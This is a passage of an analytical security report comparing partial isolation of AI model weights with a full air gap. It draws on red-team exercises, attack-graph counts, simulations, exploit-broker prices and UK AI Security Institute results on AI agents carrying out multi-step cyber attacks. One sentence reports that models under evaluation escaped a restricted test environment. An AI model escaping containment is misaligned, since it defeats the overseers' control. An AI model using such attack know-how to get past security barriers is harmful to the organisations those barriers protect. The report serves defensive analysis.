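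The team found the records in every round, so the separation only delayed the intrusion. By Schwartau's condition, defenders who need two hours to detect and stop an intruder would fail on the flat network and under the loosest policy but succeed under the two stricter ones, while defenders who need five hours would fail on all four. Every layout kept its connection to the internet, so the tests don't show how an air gap would have performed.

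### Exercises that end without success

The better a system's isolation, the more often a red team will run out of time before its attack succeeds. An unfinished exercise still gives a lower bound on how long the attack takes, which statisticians call a censored value.

In an invented example, three teams attack a flat network and reach the target in 4, 6 and 9 hours, an average of 6.3. Three other teams of equal skill each get 40 hours to attack a partially isolated version. Two succeed, after 14 and 22 hours, and the third is still trying when its time runs out. The estimate of how much longer the attack takes depends on how the analyst counts the third team.

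| Treatment of the unfinished run | Flat network | Partially isolated | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | 6.3 hours | 18 hours | 2.8 |
| Compare the middle values | 6 hours | 22 hours | 3.7 |
| Count it as 40 hours | 6.3 hours | at least 25.3 hours | at least 4.0 |
| Assume a constant rate of success | 6.3 hours | 38 hours | 6.0 |

Leaving the run out is wrong because it discards the case in which the defence did best. The median, or middle value, is the safest choice because it stays at 22 hours however much longer the third team would have needed, even if that team would never have succeeded. The last row divides the hours that all three teams worked (14 + 22 + 40 = 76) by the two successes. This uses all the data, but it relies on the constant rate that Littlewood and colleagues questioned, and so assumes that the third team would eventually have succeeded.

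As with exfiltration times, the protection retained depends on how long an attacker can work before someone intervenes. If attacks succeed at a constant rate, an attacker who has 10 hours succeeds 79% of the time on the flat network and 23% of the time on the isolated one. Assuming an air gap would have stopped every attack over the network, partial isolation retains 71% of its protection. An attacker who has 40 hours almost always succeeds on the flat network and succeeds 65% of the time on the isolated one, so partial isolation retains only 35%. Both figures come from the same exercises, so a red-team result stated without a time limit can support either one.

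Testing the air gap itself with only a few teams would not help much. If three more teams each spent 40 hours on an air-gapped version and all failed, those 120 hours would rule out an average time to success below about 40 hours, at 95% confidence and assuming a constant success rate. The estimated average for the partially isolated network was already 38 hours, so three failures would barely distinguish the two, and a useful comparison would need many more trials.

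### AI agents as red teams

Human testers are expensive to hire in large numbers, and they remember what they learned in earlier attempts. An AI agent can start each attempt with no memory of the previous one, which removes the learning problem in the Bishop Fox tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, has agents attack simulated networks called cyber ranges.

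*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from the Institute, reports results for seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two cyber ranges. One range simulates a company network and takes 32 steps to complete, and the other simulates an industrial control system and takes seven. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the company network rose from 1.7 for the oldest model to 9.8 for the newest. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, and required no special skill from the person running the agent. On the industrial range, even the most recent models averaged fewer than 1.5 steps.

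Newer models soon completed the whole attack chain on the company network. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in three of ten attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten.

Tokens are close to the measure of effort Littlewood and colleagues had in mind, and the share of attempts that succeed within a budget directly estimates 1 − R(e). Three successes in ten attempts put R at about 0.7 for that model and budget. With so few attempts, though, the true chance of success could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%.

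Counting completed steps can overstate how much of an attack a model can carry out. The best run among the first seven models completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but those steps made up only about 6 of the 14 hours (43%) that a human expert would need for the whole attack. In a theft, completing most of the steps also yields no data if the attacker fails before reaching it.

Clock time is an even less reliable measure of effort for AI agents than for people. An attacker who can pay for a hundred agents can run them at once, much as the Bishop Fox testers ran their scans, so the attack takes less time but the same effort. The agents are also improving quickly. One measure of their ability is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured in hours of a human expert's work. In February 2026 the Institute estimated that the horizon for cyber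 tasks, at 80% reliability, was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that pace, the horizon would triple in about seven and a half months, enough to offset a barrier that triples the expert hours an attack takes. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above the trend.

An estimate in hours from a 2020 exercise is a poor guide to how long an attack would take in late 2026. The ratio between the times for two layouts may stay accurate for longer, provided the same attacker tries both. But it can change too, because a barrier that mainly takes patience to get past slows a person more than it slows software.

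The Institute's results don't include such a ratio. Its two ranges differ in much more than isolation, so the lower scores on the industrial one can't be attributed to isolation. As Digital Watch notes, the ranges also lack active defenders and any penalty for setting off alerts, so a completed chain doesn't show whether the attacker would have been caught. Such agents also need to be contained during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under evaluation had escaped from a restricted test environment. In *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026), security experts called for true air gaps around such tests.

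### Testing only the way out

At SL4, RAND describes a different exercise, in which software and people inside the protected setup continually try to send data out. The testers start where a successful intruder would end up, so their results bear directly on the last factor, the chance of getting the data out. Continual testing can also catch a fault that appears between yearly red-team exercises, such as when someone changes a gateway's rules and accidentally opens a path.

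Continuous testing produces many attempts, which helps with the problem of small samples. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the chance that the next one succeeds is probably below 1%. But repeating the same trick 300 times is hardly more informative than trying it once, and testers can only try channels they have thought of, while a state attacker may know others.

These tests don't measure how hard it is to get in, because the organisation has already put the testers and their software inside. An organisation could have a perfect record on them even if any visitor could walk into its building.

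This omission distorts the comparison with an air gap. In the earlier invented example, the output limit cut the chance of getting the data out from 1 to 0.625, and the air gap cut it to 0.5. Someone who tested only this step would conclude that the output limit retains 0.375 / 0.5, or 75%, of the air gap's protection. But the air gap also halved the chance of getting in. When both steps are counted, the output limit retains 0.375 / 0.75, or 50%.

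## What does counting entry points and attack paths show?

A red team can report only on the routes it tries, but an analyst with a plan of the network can list and count every known route, including those nobody has attempted. This is inexpensive, easy to repeat after every change to the network, and doesn't depend on a tester's skill. It is harder to tell how much protection a lower count provides, because a network with half as many entry points isn't necessarily half as easy to steal data from.

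### Entry points

A system's attack surface is all the points at which an attacker can send something in or get something out. In an early attempt to measure it, Michael Howard, a security specialist at Microsoft, listed 17 features of Windows that attackers often use, such as open network connections and enabled guest accounts, and combined them into one score. Howard, Jon Pincus and Jeannette Wing then scored seven versions of Windows this way. The results agreed with existing beliefs about which versions were safer, which is encouraging but weak evidence for the method.

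Howard's list required detailed knowledge of Windows. Pratyusa Manadhata and Wing replaced it with a rule that works for any software. They count the functions, connections and stored data through which data can enter or leave the program. They weight each item by the damage an attacker could do with it, divided by the effort of reaching it.

Analysts set the weights by judgement, and their choices can change which system ranks as safer. Suppose system A has one service that anyone can reach, with a damage score of 5 and an effort score of 1, so its attack surface is 5/1 = 5. System B has six services that only administrators can reach, each with a damage score of 5 and an effort score of 5, so its attack surface is 6 × 5/5 = 6. A looks safer. But if the analyst gives getting an administrator's password an effort score of 10, B's attack surface falls to 3 and B looks safer.

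The totals have no unit, and a score of 6 doesn't mean a breach is twice as likely as with a score of 3. Mobility Engineering Technology's *A Formal Model of the Attack Surface of a Software System*, a summary for engineers, therefore recommends the measure mainly for comparing successive versions of the same program. An air-gapped system and a partially isolated one differ much more than two such versions do. If the analyst counts only network services, the air-gapped system scores zero by definition, no matter how many people carry drives in and out.

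### Attack paths and unknown flaws

An entry point matters only if an attacker can use it to get further into the network. An attack graph shows the steps an attacker could take and how each one makes others possible. In *Towards a Zero-Trust Micro-segmentation Network Security Strategy*, Basta, Ikram and colleagues (2021) built an attack graph of a university's network by giving a program the network's firewall rules and a scanner's list of vulnerabilities.

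A scanner finds only vulnerabilities that somebody has already reported. Strong attackers also use zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that the vendor and defenders don't yet know about or haven't fixed. Lingyu Wang, Sushil Jajodia and colleagues proposed a measure for this problem, called k-zero-day safety. It assumes that any program might contain an unknown flaw, and asks how many different ones an attacker would need:

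k = the smallest number of distinct zero-days on any path to the asset

A step that uses a stolen password or a known vulnerability adds nothing to the count. Two steps that use the same flaw in the same program add only one.

In an invented example, a company keeps its model weights on one server. Outsiders can attack three services on the company's office network: a public website, a remote login for staff and the e-mail program on a researcher's computer. The company considers three designs.

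- **Open.** The server is on the office network and offers a file service. An attacker who takes over the website or the remote login needs a second flaw, in the file service. The researcher's computer has a saved password for the file service, so an attacker who comes in by e-mail needs only one flaw.
- **Partly isolated.** The server sits behind a gateway that passes only short requests and answers. An attacker coming over the network needs a flaw in an office service, another in the gateway and a third in the program that handles requests on the server. The researcher carries larger files in and out on a drive. An attacker can use the drive with two flaws, one in the e-mail program and one in the program that reads the drive.
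- **Air-gapped.** The company removes the gateway, but the researcher still carries the drive.

In all three designs, an administrator could copy the weights without using any flaw.

| | Open | Partly isolated | Air-gapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services exposed to less trusted networks | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Paths over the network | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Paths by drive | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Paths through an insider | 1 | 1 | 1 |
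| All paths | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Fewest zero-days, over the network | 1 | 3 | no path |
| Fewest zero-days, by drive | no path | 2 | 2 |
| Fewest zero-days, with an insider | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Putting different counts into the formula for protection retained, in place of probabilities, gives very different results for the gateway design. Counting exposed services gives 67%, because partial isolation achieves two of the air gap's three reductions. Counting paths gives −50%, because partial isolation adds the drive without removing any network path. For outsiders, k rises from 1 to 2 under both partial isolation and the air gap, which gives 100%. If insiders are included, k is zero in every design and the ratio is undefined. None of these figures estimates protection retained, because the inputs are counts rather than probabilities of theft.

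An insider is the easiest route into each of these designs, but including insiders makes k useless for comparing them. It makes sense to report k separately for the network, media and people, as the table does.

The value of k also depends on what software the company buys. If the gateway and the request program share a component with an unknown flaw, one zero-day compromises both, and k over the network drops from 3 to 2. If the e-mail program also uses the component, k drops to 1, and by this measure the gateway adds no protection.

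Even when k is correct, the protection it represents depends on the attacker. Suppose an attacker has a working zero-day for any given program with probability q, independently for each program. A path that needs k of them is then open with probability q^k. If q = 0.2, raising k from 2 to 3 cuts the chance from 4% to 0.8%, but if q = 0.9, it cuts the chance only from 81% to 73%. RAND similarly warns that defending against an attacker with 50 zero-days is very different from defending against one with 2. According to RAND, Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear facilities, and a spying operation against the security company Kaspersky each used at least four, so attackers have already used more zero-days on one target than a k of 2 or 3 requires. Zero-days also vary in difficulty, with market prices that differ by a factor of 250, but k counts them all equally.

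### Measurements of segmented networks

Most published counts concern segmentation, the division of a network into separated zones. Segmentation is milder than an air gap and usually leaves the internet connection in place. Basta and colleagues calculated how micro-segmentation would affect two real networks, a university's with 300 machines and a care organisation's with 238. They report improvements of 60% to 90% in exposure (how widely machines can connect) and robustness (how well the network resists an attacker with a goal). One of the four authors works for ditno, a company that sells micro-segmentation.

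The improvements are in properties of graphs. Nobody attacked the networks or counted breaches before and after. The size of the improvement also depends heavily on the property chosen, as the university's results show.

| Property of the university network | Flat | Segmented | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted connections between machines | 90,000 | 4,045 | −96% |
| Pairs of machines linked by some chain of connections | 100% | 94.4% | −5.6% |
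| Number of shortest attack paths | 1,633,440 | 3,455 | −99.8% |
| Average length of those paths, in steps | 5 | 10 | doubled |
| Length of the easiest path, in steps | 2 | 2 | none |
| Number of paths that short | 359 | 265 | −26% |
| Average calculated risk of compromise | | | −20% |

The easiest path still had two steps. An attacker who knows the network well will look for such a path, so the 265 paths that remain matter much more to that attacker than the 1.6 million that were removed. Permitted connections fell by 96%, but an attacker could still get from almost any machine to almost any other by going through intermediate machines.

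The figure in the last row is the closest to a probability. Basta and colleagues calculated it by combining the graph with standard severity scores for each vulnerability. For example, one machine's calculated risk fell from 0.8 to 0.64, although the number of risky settings and connections involving it fell from 38 to three. They say the reduction was modest because segmentation leaves the vulnerabilities themselves as severe as before. Severity scores are a rough substitute for an attacker's chance of success, so the 20% is no more reliable than the other figures, but it is a good reason not to treat a 96% cut in connections as a 96% cut in risk.

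A newer measure reduces the graph to one number. Dube (2026), in *How segmented is my network?*, defines segmentedness as the share of pairs of machines that the network's rules forbid to communicate directly:

S = 1 − (permitted pairs / all possible pairs)

A network of 1,000 machines has 499,500 pairs, too many to test routinely, so Dube tests a random sample. For a margin of error of ±0.1 at 95% confidence, the sample needs at least 97 pairs (1.96² / (4 × 0.1²) = 96.04, rounded up), regardless of the network's size. If 29 of the 97 pairs can connect, the estimated segmentedness is about 0.7, and the true value probably lies between 0.6 and 0.8.

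That is precise enough to track a large reorganisation but too coarse for a protected enclave, where a single link can matter. When none of the 97 pairs connects, the usual formula gives a margin of zero, which is absurd. Dube instead starts by assuming that about 1% of pairs can connect in a typical well-segmented network, and concludes with 95% confidence that the true share is below 1.5%. Without that assumption, the limit would be about 3%. Even 1.5% of the pairs in a network of 1,000 machines is about 7,500 open links.

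The measure also leaves out many of the differences between partial isolation and an air gap. Dube excludes connections to the internet and movement through intermediate machines. Dube also treats every link as two-way and either open or closed, so a data diode, a line capped at 400 KB per hour and an unrestricted cable would all count the same.

Networks with similar segmentedness can differ in how far an attacker can spread. In both networks that Basta and colleagues studied, the rules forbade about 95% of direct connections after segmentation, so their segmentedness was nearly equal. But an attacker moving from machine to machine could still get from one machine to the other in 94% of pairs at the university, compared with 73% at the care organisation. They attribute the university's higher figure to its larger number of management services, which connect to many machines.

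### Simulated attacks

Simulations add attackers and time to the graph. Wagner, Şahin and colleagues (2017) at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that works for the US military, compared six layouts of a 250-machine network in *Quantifying the mission impact of network-level cyber defensive mitigations*. One layout had no internal barriers, one had four zones and four had finer divisions. An attacker who got into a zone spread from machine to machine at one of several speeds until the defenders cleaned the zone. The results came from 1,500 simulated runs.

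Without barriers, the average machine was available 85.2% of the time. With four zones, the figure rose to 96.8% and varied far less from run to run. The four finer divisions didn't reliably do better. The best reached 97.2%, but two had slightly lower average availability than the network with no barriers. All four still show gains of 34% to 62% on the paper's combined score, because that score also rises with more consistent results and shorter delays to the organisation's work.

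The simulation treats every compromised machine as unavailable until someone cleans it. This makes availability an odd measure for theft, because a spy copying model weights would try to keep the machine running normally.

A later study from the same laboratory, *Automatic Generation of Cyber Architectures Optimized for Security, Cost, and Mission Performance* by Wagner, Şahin and colleagues, addresses the question more directly by simulating how often attackers would be inside a zone. The researchers based several of the model's rates on published vulnerability data. In the model, each program acquires a new vulnerability every 65 days on average. Attackers take about five days to develop an exploit and another five to use it. At the starting settings, defenders patch each program about every 30 days and clean each zone about once a year.

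A search program then tried different layouts, starting from a single zone with 15 programs that communicated with the internet. Attackers were inside that network 67% of the time. When security was the only goal, the search produced a layout with nine zones, and attackers were inside the average zone 16.5% of the time. When cost and working efficiency counted as well, it produced a layout with fewer zones, and the figure fell to 13%. Some zones in this layout were several steps away from the internet, so attackers had to pass through other zones to reach them. The security-only search had evidently missed a better layout, so 16.5% isn't the lowest figure possible with nine zones. Still, the comparison suggests that the number of steps from the internet can matter more than the number of zones.

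The search couldn't produce an air gap, because Wagner and colleagues required at least three programs to communicate with the internet. All the simulated attackers come from the internet, so an air-gapped network would have a simulated risk of zero. The 13% layout would therefore keep (0.67 − 0.13) / 0.67, or 81%, of the air gap's protection. Adding drives and insiders to the simulation would raise all three risks by unknown amounts. The average over zones may also differ a lot from the risk in the one zone that holds the weights.

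The benefit of depth also depends on the model's assumption that programs acquire vulnerabilities independently. This favours the defender, because an attacker usually has to wait for a new vulnerability at each step. Like the formula for time to compromise, the model leaves out flaws that several zones share. Its 30-day patching cycle also fits publicly known vulnerabilities better than zero-days. RAND cites a median of five years between an exploit developer finding a zero-day and an outsider finding it too.

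### Independent layers and shared flaws

RAND's benchmarks call for two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND counts a layer as independent if the security team believes it would hold even after an attacker had completely defeated all the others. RAND wants more layers at the higher levels because it expects attackers there to have many zero-days.

RAND gives no failure rates. To see what the layers might be worth, suppose each has a 10% chance of failing against a given attacker. If the failures are independent in the statistical sense, the chance that n layers all fail is 0.1^n, which for four layers is one in 10,000. Now suppose there is also a 2% chance that the attacker has a flaw that defeats every layer at once. The chance of total failure becomes

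0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1^n

| Layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a 2% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (SL3) | 1 in 100 | 3.0% |
| 4 (SL4) | 1 in 10,000 | 2.0% |
| 8 (SL5) | 1 in 100 million | 2.0% |

With four layers, the shared flaw makes total failure about 200 times as likely. Going from four layers to eight then barely reduces the risk, whereas halving the chance of a shared flaw would halve it. The flaw could be in an operating system that all the layers use or in a component from one supplier. It could also be an administrator with the passwords to every layer, which k-zero-day safety would leave out because it counts only software flaws.

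Two gateways of the same model can meet RAND's definition because each can hold when the other is down, but the same zero-day can defeat both. RAND also wants reviewers to test each layer separately and to treat the failure of one as a failure of the whole system. That strict rule will expose a weak layer, but layers that pass separate tests may still fail together. A red team could look for shared flaws by trying whatever defeated one layer on the others.

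Shared flaws have the opposite effect on alternative paths. If three independent routes to the weights each have a 10% chance of being open, the chance that at least one is open is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If all three depend on the same flaw in one gateway, the chance is 10%. An analyst who knows the number of layers and paths but not which flaws they share can therefore overestimate or underestimate the risk.

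### Where counts are reliable

Some designs can be compared without estimating probabilities. If a company closes a connection and changes nothing else, an attacker gains no new paths, so the network can't have become easier to steal from. The same reasoning can rank any two designs when one has all of the other's paths and more. It doesn't apply in the worked example because the gateway design closes the easy route through the file service but opens a new one by drive. This difference is visible in the lists of paths but not in the totals, 4 and 5.

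Evidence also suggests that vulnerabilities cluster in the code that attack-surface measures identify. *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces* (2015) estimates the attack surface of Windows 8 from crash records, on the reasoning that outside input can reach code involved in crashes. The estimated surface included 48.4% of the system's program files but 94.6% of the known vulnerabilities. On average, a file inside it had about 19 times as many known vulnerabilities as a file outside it. Part of that gap may arise because researchers search hardest in code they can reach, but attackers have the same reason to search there.

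Counting is most useful for finding links that nobody meant to leave open. After segmentation, Basta and colleagues' graphs had a few peaks, which represented shared services for backups, logins and clock synchronisation. These services still connected to a large part of the network and would be valuable to an attacker. An organisation can act on such a finding without knowing an attacker's chance of success.

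The search has to be complete, though, because random sampling is likely to miss a single mistake. Suppose an enclave of 20 machines sits beside an office network of 1,000, with one forbidden link left open between them. A random sample of 97 pairs from the combined network has about a 1 in 5,400 chance of including that link. But only 20,000 pairs cross the boundary, so a program can test them all. RAND's SL4 benchmark similarly calls for organisations to shrink the critical attack surface until people can review, harden and test all of it, often by hand.

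## What would an attack cost the attacker?

Every flaw an attacker needs and every barrier they have to cross costs them something. An analyst who can't estimate the chance of a theft may still be able to estimate its price, and then ask who would pay it. Isolation deters an attacker if it raises the price above their budget, or above what the stolen data are worth to them. The second condition means that an attack is worth trying only if

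p × V > C + L

Here p is the chance of success, V the value of the data to the attacker, C the cost of the operation, and L the expected loss from exposure, such as ruined tools, arrests or diplomatic trouble. Isolation can lower p and raise both C and L.

For model weights, the value to the attacker, V, is large. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. If an attacker values a stolen model at a training cost of $200 million and has a 10% chance of success, any attempt that costs less than $20 million in total is worth making. A state that wants the model for military reasons may value it even more. The attacker's budget, such as $1 million for OC3 or $10 million for OC4, is therefore usually the tighter limit.

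Attackers can choose the cheapest route, so the cost of robbing a system is the cost of that route. In an invented example, the cheapest theft costs $500,000 from an open system, $2.5 million under partial isolation and $5 million across an air gap. Partial isolation keeps all of the air gap's protection against an attacker with $1 million, who can afford to rob only the open system. It keeps none against an attacker with $3 million, who can also afford to rob the partially isolated one. An attacker with $10 million can afford all three thefts, so the air gap gives no protection and the share kept is undefined.

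### What exploits sell for

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Brokers buy exploits for zero-days from researchers and sell them to governments, and some brokers publish their offers. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* collects these offers as of early 2026. The following offers come from Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates.

| Target | Advertised payment |
|---|---|
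| Firewall, router or similar boundary device | $50,000–100,000 |
| Windows or Linux, for someone already on the machine who wants full control | $100,000 |
| Outlook e-mail program | $300,000 |
| Escape from a virtual machine to the computer that runs it | $500,000 |
| Chrome browser on a desktop, complete attack | $1.5 million |
| iPhone, with no action by the user | $5–7 million |

Exploits for boundary devices, which separate a partially isolated network from the outside, are the cheapest items on the list. TrendAI, which sells security products, argues that they are underpriced for the access they give, and cheap enough for a state to use once and lose. A low price may reflect weak demand rather than flaws that are easy to find. The list has no entry for data diodes or high-grade cross domain solutions, which have far fewer users than ordinary firewalls, so using $100,000 as the price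 of breaking one would be a guess.

Advertised offers can differ greatly from what people pay. SecurityWeek reported that the Russian broker Operation Zero was offering $20 million for phone exploits, while its competitors publicly offered at most about $3 million. Actual payments are rarely made public, but the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* (2026) describes one case. Peter Williams stole eight exploit components from an American contractor and sold them to a Russian broker for up to $4 million in total, or at most $500,000 each on average. Components are worth less than complete attacks, which may explain much of the difference. In the draft essay *What Is a Bug Worth?*, Ellis (2026) attributes most of the confusion over prices to people mixing up a flaw, a component of an exploit, a chain of components and the access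 the chain provides.

The buyer may also pay far more than the researcher receives. *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025) draws on interviews with about thirty people in and around the trade. One of them, a former US cyber official, said a poorly informed researcher might sell a good flaw for $100,000, and it could cost the final customer $750,000 to $1 million after passing through middlemen.

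### Adding up an operation

Exploits are only part of an attack's cost. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, an earlier RAND study (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), lists other costs, including salaries, copies of the target device, a test laboratory and the work of fitting an exploit into an operation. The following invented estimate is for an attacker who gets in through an employee's e-mail to reach weights held behind a commercial firewall.

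| Item | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit for the e-mail program | $300,000 | Crowdfense's offer |
| Exploit for the firewall | $100,000 | Crowdfense's offer |
| Exploit for full control of the server | $100,000 | Crowdfense's offer |
| Five staff for six months | $500,000 | Assumed, at $200,000 per person per year |
| Copies of the equipment for testing | $100,000 | Assumed |
| Expected loss from exposure | $100,000 | Assumed 20% chance of losing all three exploits |
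| **Total** | **$1.2 million** | |

This cost is slightly above the budget of an OC3 operation and far below that of an OC4 operation. If middlemen raise the price of the exploits tenfold, to $5 million, the expected loss rises to $1 million and the total to $6.6 million. The estimate is therefore uncertain by a factor of five or more, not counting uncertainty about how many exploits the attack needs.

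The price of a zero-day can also overstate the cost of an attack, because an attacker can use a known exploit against a gateway whose owner is slow to update it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal*, mature military and intelligence organisations still mainly use known exploits. TrendAI describes a group that began attacking an Ivanti remote-access product about a month after the company had released a fix.

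With a full air gap, an attacker has no firewall to defeat but still has to pay to get something or someone inside. The equipment can be cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. Persuading an employee to plug it in is harder to price. Williams, a convicted insider, sold national security software for up to $4 million over three years, which is well within an OC4 budget. But one case doesn't show what a typical employee would demand, or how many would refuse at any price. A bribe also has to compensate for the risk of prison, and Williams was sentenced to more than seven years.

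### How long an exploit stays useful

An exploit loses most of its value once the vendor fixes the flaw, so its cost should be spread over its useful life. The most detailed public figures come from Ablon and Bogart, who studied more than 200 exploits that a private group held between 2002 and 2016. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average before an outsider found and disclosed the flaw. A quarter lasted less than about 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. In a typical year, outsiders discovered about 5.7% of the stockpile.

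If exploits are lost at a constant rate, a mean life of 6.9 years implies losing about 13.5% of a stockpile every year, more than double the 5.7%. The 5.7% is the median of yearly results that varied widely, while the 6.9 years comes from a model fitted to 127 of the exploits. An analyst who needs a depreciation rate should probably try both.

Exploits the group had bought from others lasted only 1.4 years on average. This shorter life raises the yearly cost in estimates based on brokers' prices. A $100,000 exploit costs about $14,500 per year of use if it lasts 6.9 years, but about $71,000 if it lasts 1.4.

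The market has changed since 2016. DeSombre Bernsen reports that attackers now often need a chain of several exploits to achieve anything on a modern business system, where one might once have been enough. Different people are also finding the same flaw independently more often, partly because a few large companies make most of the world's software. These repeat discoveries should shorten the time an exploit stays useful, but the interviews don't give a new average.

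DeSombre Bernsen's sources say an exploit for a widely used product may take six to eighteen months of full-time work to develop. Ablon and Bogart found a median of 22 days, but they counted only from the moment a researcher had an exploitable flaw. The newer figure includes the search for a flaw, so comparing the two doesn't show that exploits have become ten times harder to develop.

### Scoring the effort instead of pricing it

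The Common Criteria, the international scheme for certifying security products, measures an attack's effort in points rather than money. Its testers look for ways to defeat a product and score each attack on five factors. The values below are from version 3.1 of the scheme's evaluation manual, with some intermediate steps for time omitted.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, two months 7, three months 10, more than six months 19 |
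| Expertise | Layperson 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Access to the target | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, custom-made 7, several custom-made kinds 9 |

A total of 20 to 24 points means that the attack requires "high" attack potential. A product earns the top resistance rating if every workable attack the testers can identify requires at least 25 points. Suppose an attack on a gateway takes two months (7 points) and requires an expert (6), restricted design documents (3), moderate access (4) and specialised equipment (4). The total is 24, so the gateway misses the top rating. If the same attack takes three months, the total is 27 and the gateway passes.

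Data diodes do well under this scheme because they have a simple job. The Dutch company Fox-IT has obtained a certificate for one at EAL7, the highest assurance level, which includes testing against high attack potential. Such a certificate is good evidence that the device passes data only one way when installed as its documents specify. It doesn't rule out that the installer connected the diode backwards or that another cable runs around it. It also doesn't cover malicious files sent in the permitted direction, or an administrator who walks out with a drive.

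The scale also stops well short of the strongest attackers. An attack that takes one expert more than six months, with public documents, unlimited access and ordinary tools, already scores 25 (19 for time and 6 for expertise). An OC4 operation has about 100 people for a year. The rating can't distinguish a device that would withstand such a team from one that would fail after eight months of one expert's work.

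### What the next attack costs a state

Another of RAND's objections to cost estimates of this kind is that a state that already maintains an attack tool doesn't pay the full cost again each time it uses it. If an analyst estimates that it costs $500,000 to buy or develop a way to take over a Chrome browser remotely, a state that already has one pays only the marginal cost of one more operation, which is much lower.

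Suppose a capability costs $3 million and is planned for use in 30 operations. It adds $100,000 to the cost of each operation, plus the expected loss from discovery, which depends on how often using the capability exposes it. If each operation has a 10% chance of permanently exposing the capability, it will serve an average of only (1 − 0.9³⁰) / 0.1, or about 9.6, operations before it is lost or reaches the planned 30.

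| Chance of discovery per operation | Expected number of operations | Cost per operation | Part due to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | $100,000 | $0 |
| 1% | 26.0 | $115,000 | $15,000 |
| 10% | 9.6 | $313,000 | $213,000 |
| 50% | 2.0 | $1.5 million | $1.4 million |

Thirty uses is plausible for a large intelligence service. RAND cites a press report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. At that scale, a defender can raise the attacker's costs more by detecting attacks than by making the first exploit harder to build. Doubling the capability's cost to $6 million adds $100,000 to the cost of an operation that nobody will notice. Raising the chance of discovery from 1% to 10% adds almost $200,000. This favours partial isolation to the extent that a few defined connections are easier to watch than an ordinary network.

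The Williams case suggests how much a lost capability can be worth. According to the Department of Justice, the eight components brought in up to $4 million, but Williams admitted that the thefts had cost the employer $35 million. The department doesn't break down the $35 million, which may include lost contracts as well as the tools.

The difference in cost between attacking a partially isolated system and an air-gapped one may also be larger at the margin, because exploits for common firewalls work against many targets, whereas recruiting an employee of one company helps only with that company. Suppose that both designs cost $3.5 million to defeat from scratch. For the partially isolated system, $3 million pays for reusable exploits and $500,000 for work specific to the target. For the air-gapped one, $900,000 pays for reusable work and $2.6 million for recruiting someone and adapting the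 attack. A state that spreads the reusable part over 30 operations pays $600,000 per partially isolated target and $2.63 million per air-gapped target, more than four times as much. The split is invented, and a gateway that no other organisation uses would favour partial isolation by making less of the attacker's work reusable.

### AI and the cost of finding weaknesses

AI is now making the reusable part cheaper. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or piece of software. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model found, developed and verified the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000 in usage costs. The researcher who supervised the model had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert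 in this branch of cryptography, and mostly helped with project management.

The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. For the smallest version, the expected work of recovering a key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to break, and nobody had deployed HAWK, so the result didn't endanger any working system. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), on a cryptography blog, notes that the attack extends well-known tools without fundamentally new mathematics. It describes this as especially concerning because other designs may have weaknesses that someone could find by patiently applying all the existing tools.

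On the Common Criteria scale, 60 hours scores 1 point and a proficient operator scores 3, so with public documents and standard equipment the discovery would score only 4. Human experts had not made it in two years. HAWK is a mathematical design and not a certified device, but the comparison shows that a score can become badly outdated if it assumes that people do the searching.

The $100,000 leaves out the researcher's salary, the cost of developing the model, any searches that found nothing and the work of checking the result, so it isn't a general price for a cryptographic flaw. Checking can take more work than finding the flaw. A second result, against a weakened form of the widely used AES cipher, cost about the same to find, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. The HAWK attack was much easier to verify because it runs from start to finish. Software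 exploits are also easier to verify, since an attacker can try them on a copy of the target.

Anthropic writes that Mythos Preview could find and exploit vulnerabilities in almost every ordinary software program the company pointed it at, and that people are struggling to check and fix flaws as fast as language models find them. Anthropic gives no cost per flaw, so its account can't replace the brokers' prices in an estimate. But it does cast doubt on those prices, because a price list from early 2026 may reflect a supply of exploits that came mostly from human researchers.

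Making flaws cheaper to find doesn't necessarily make attacks cheaper by the same factor, because defenders and rival attackers can search too. The yearly cost of keeping one working exploit is roughly its development cost divided by its useful life in years. If AI cuts the development cost to a tenth and the useful life to a fifth, the yearly cost only halves. The attacker gains more if flaws are found quickly but owners take months to install fixes.

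### Does cheaper discovery hurt partial isolation more?

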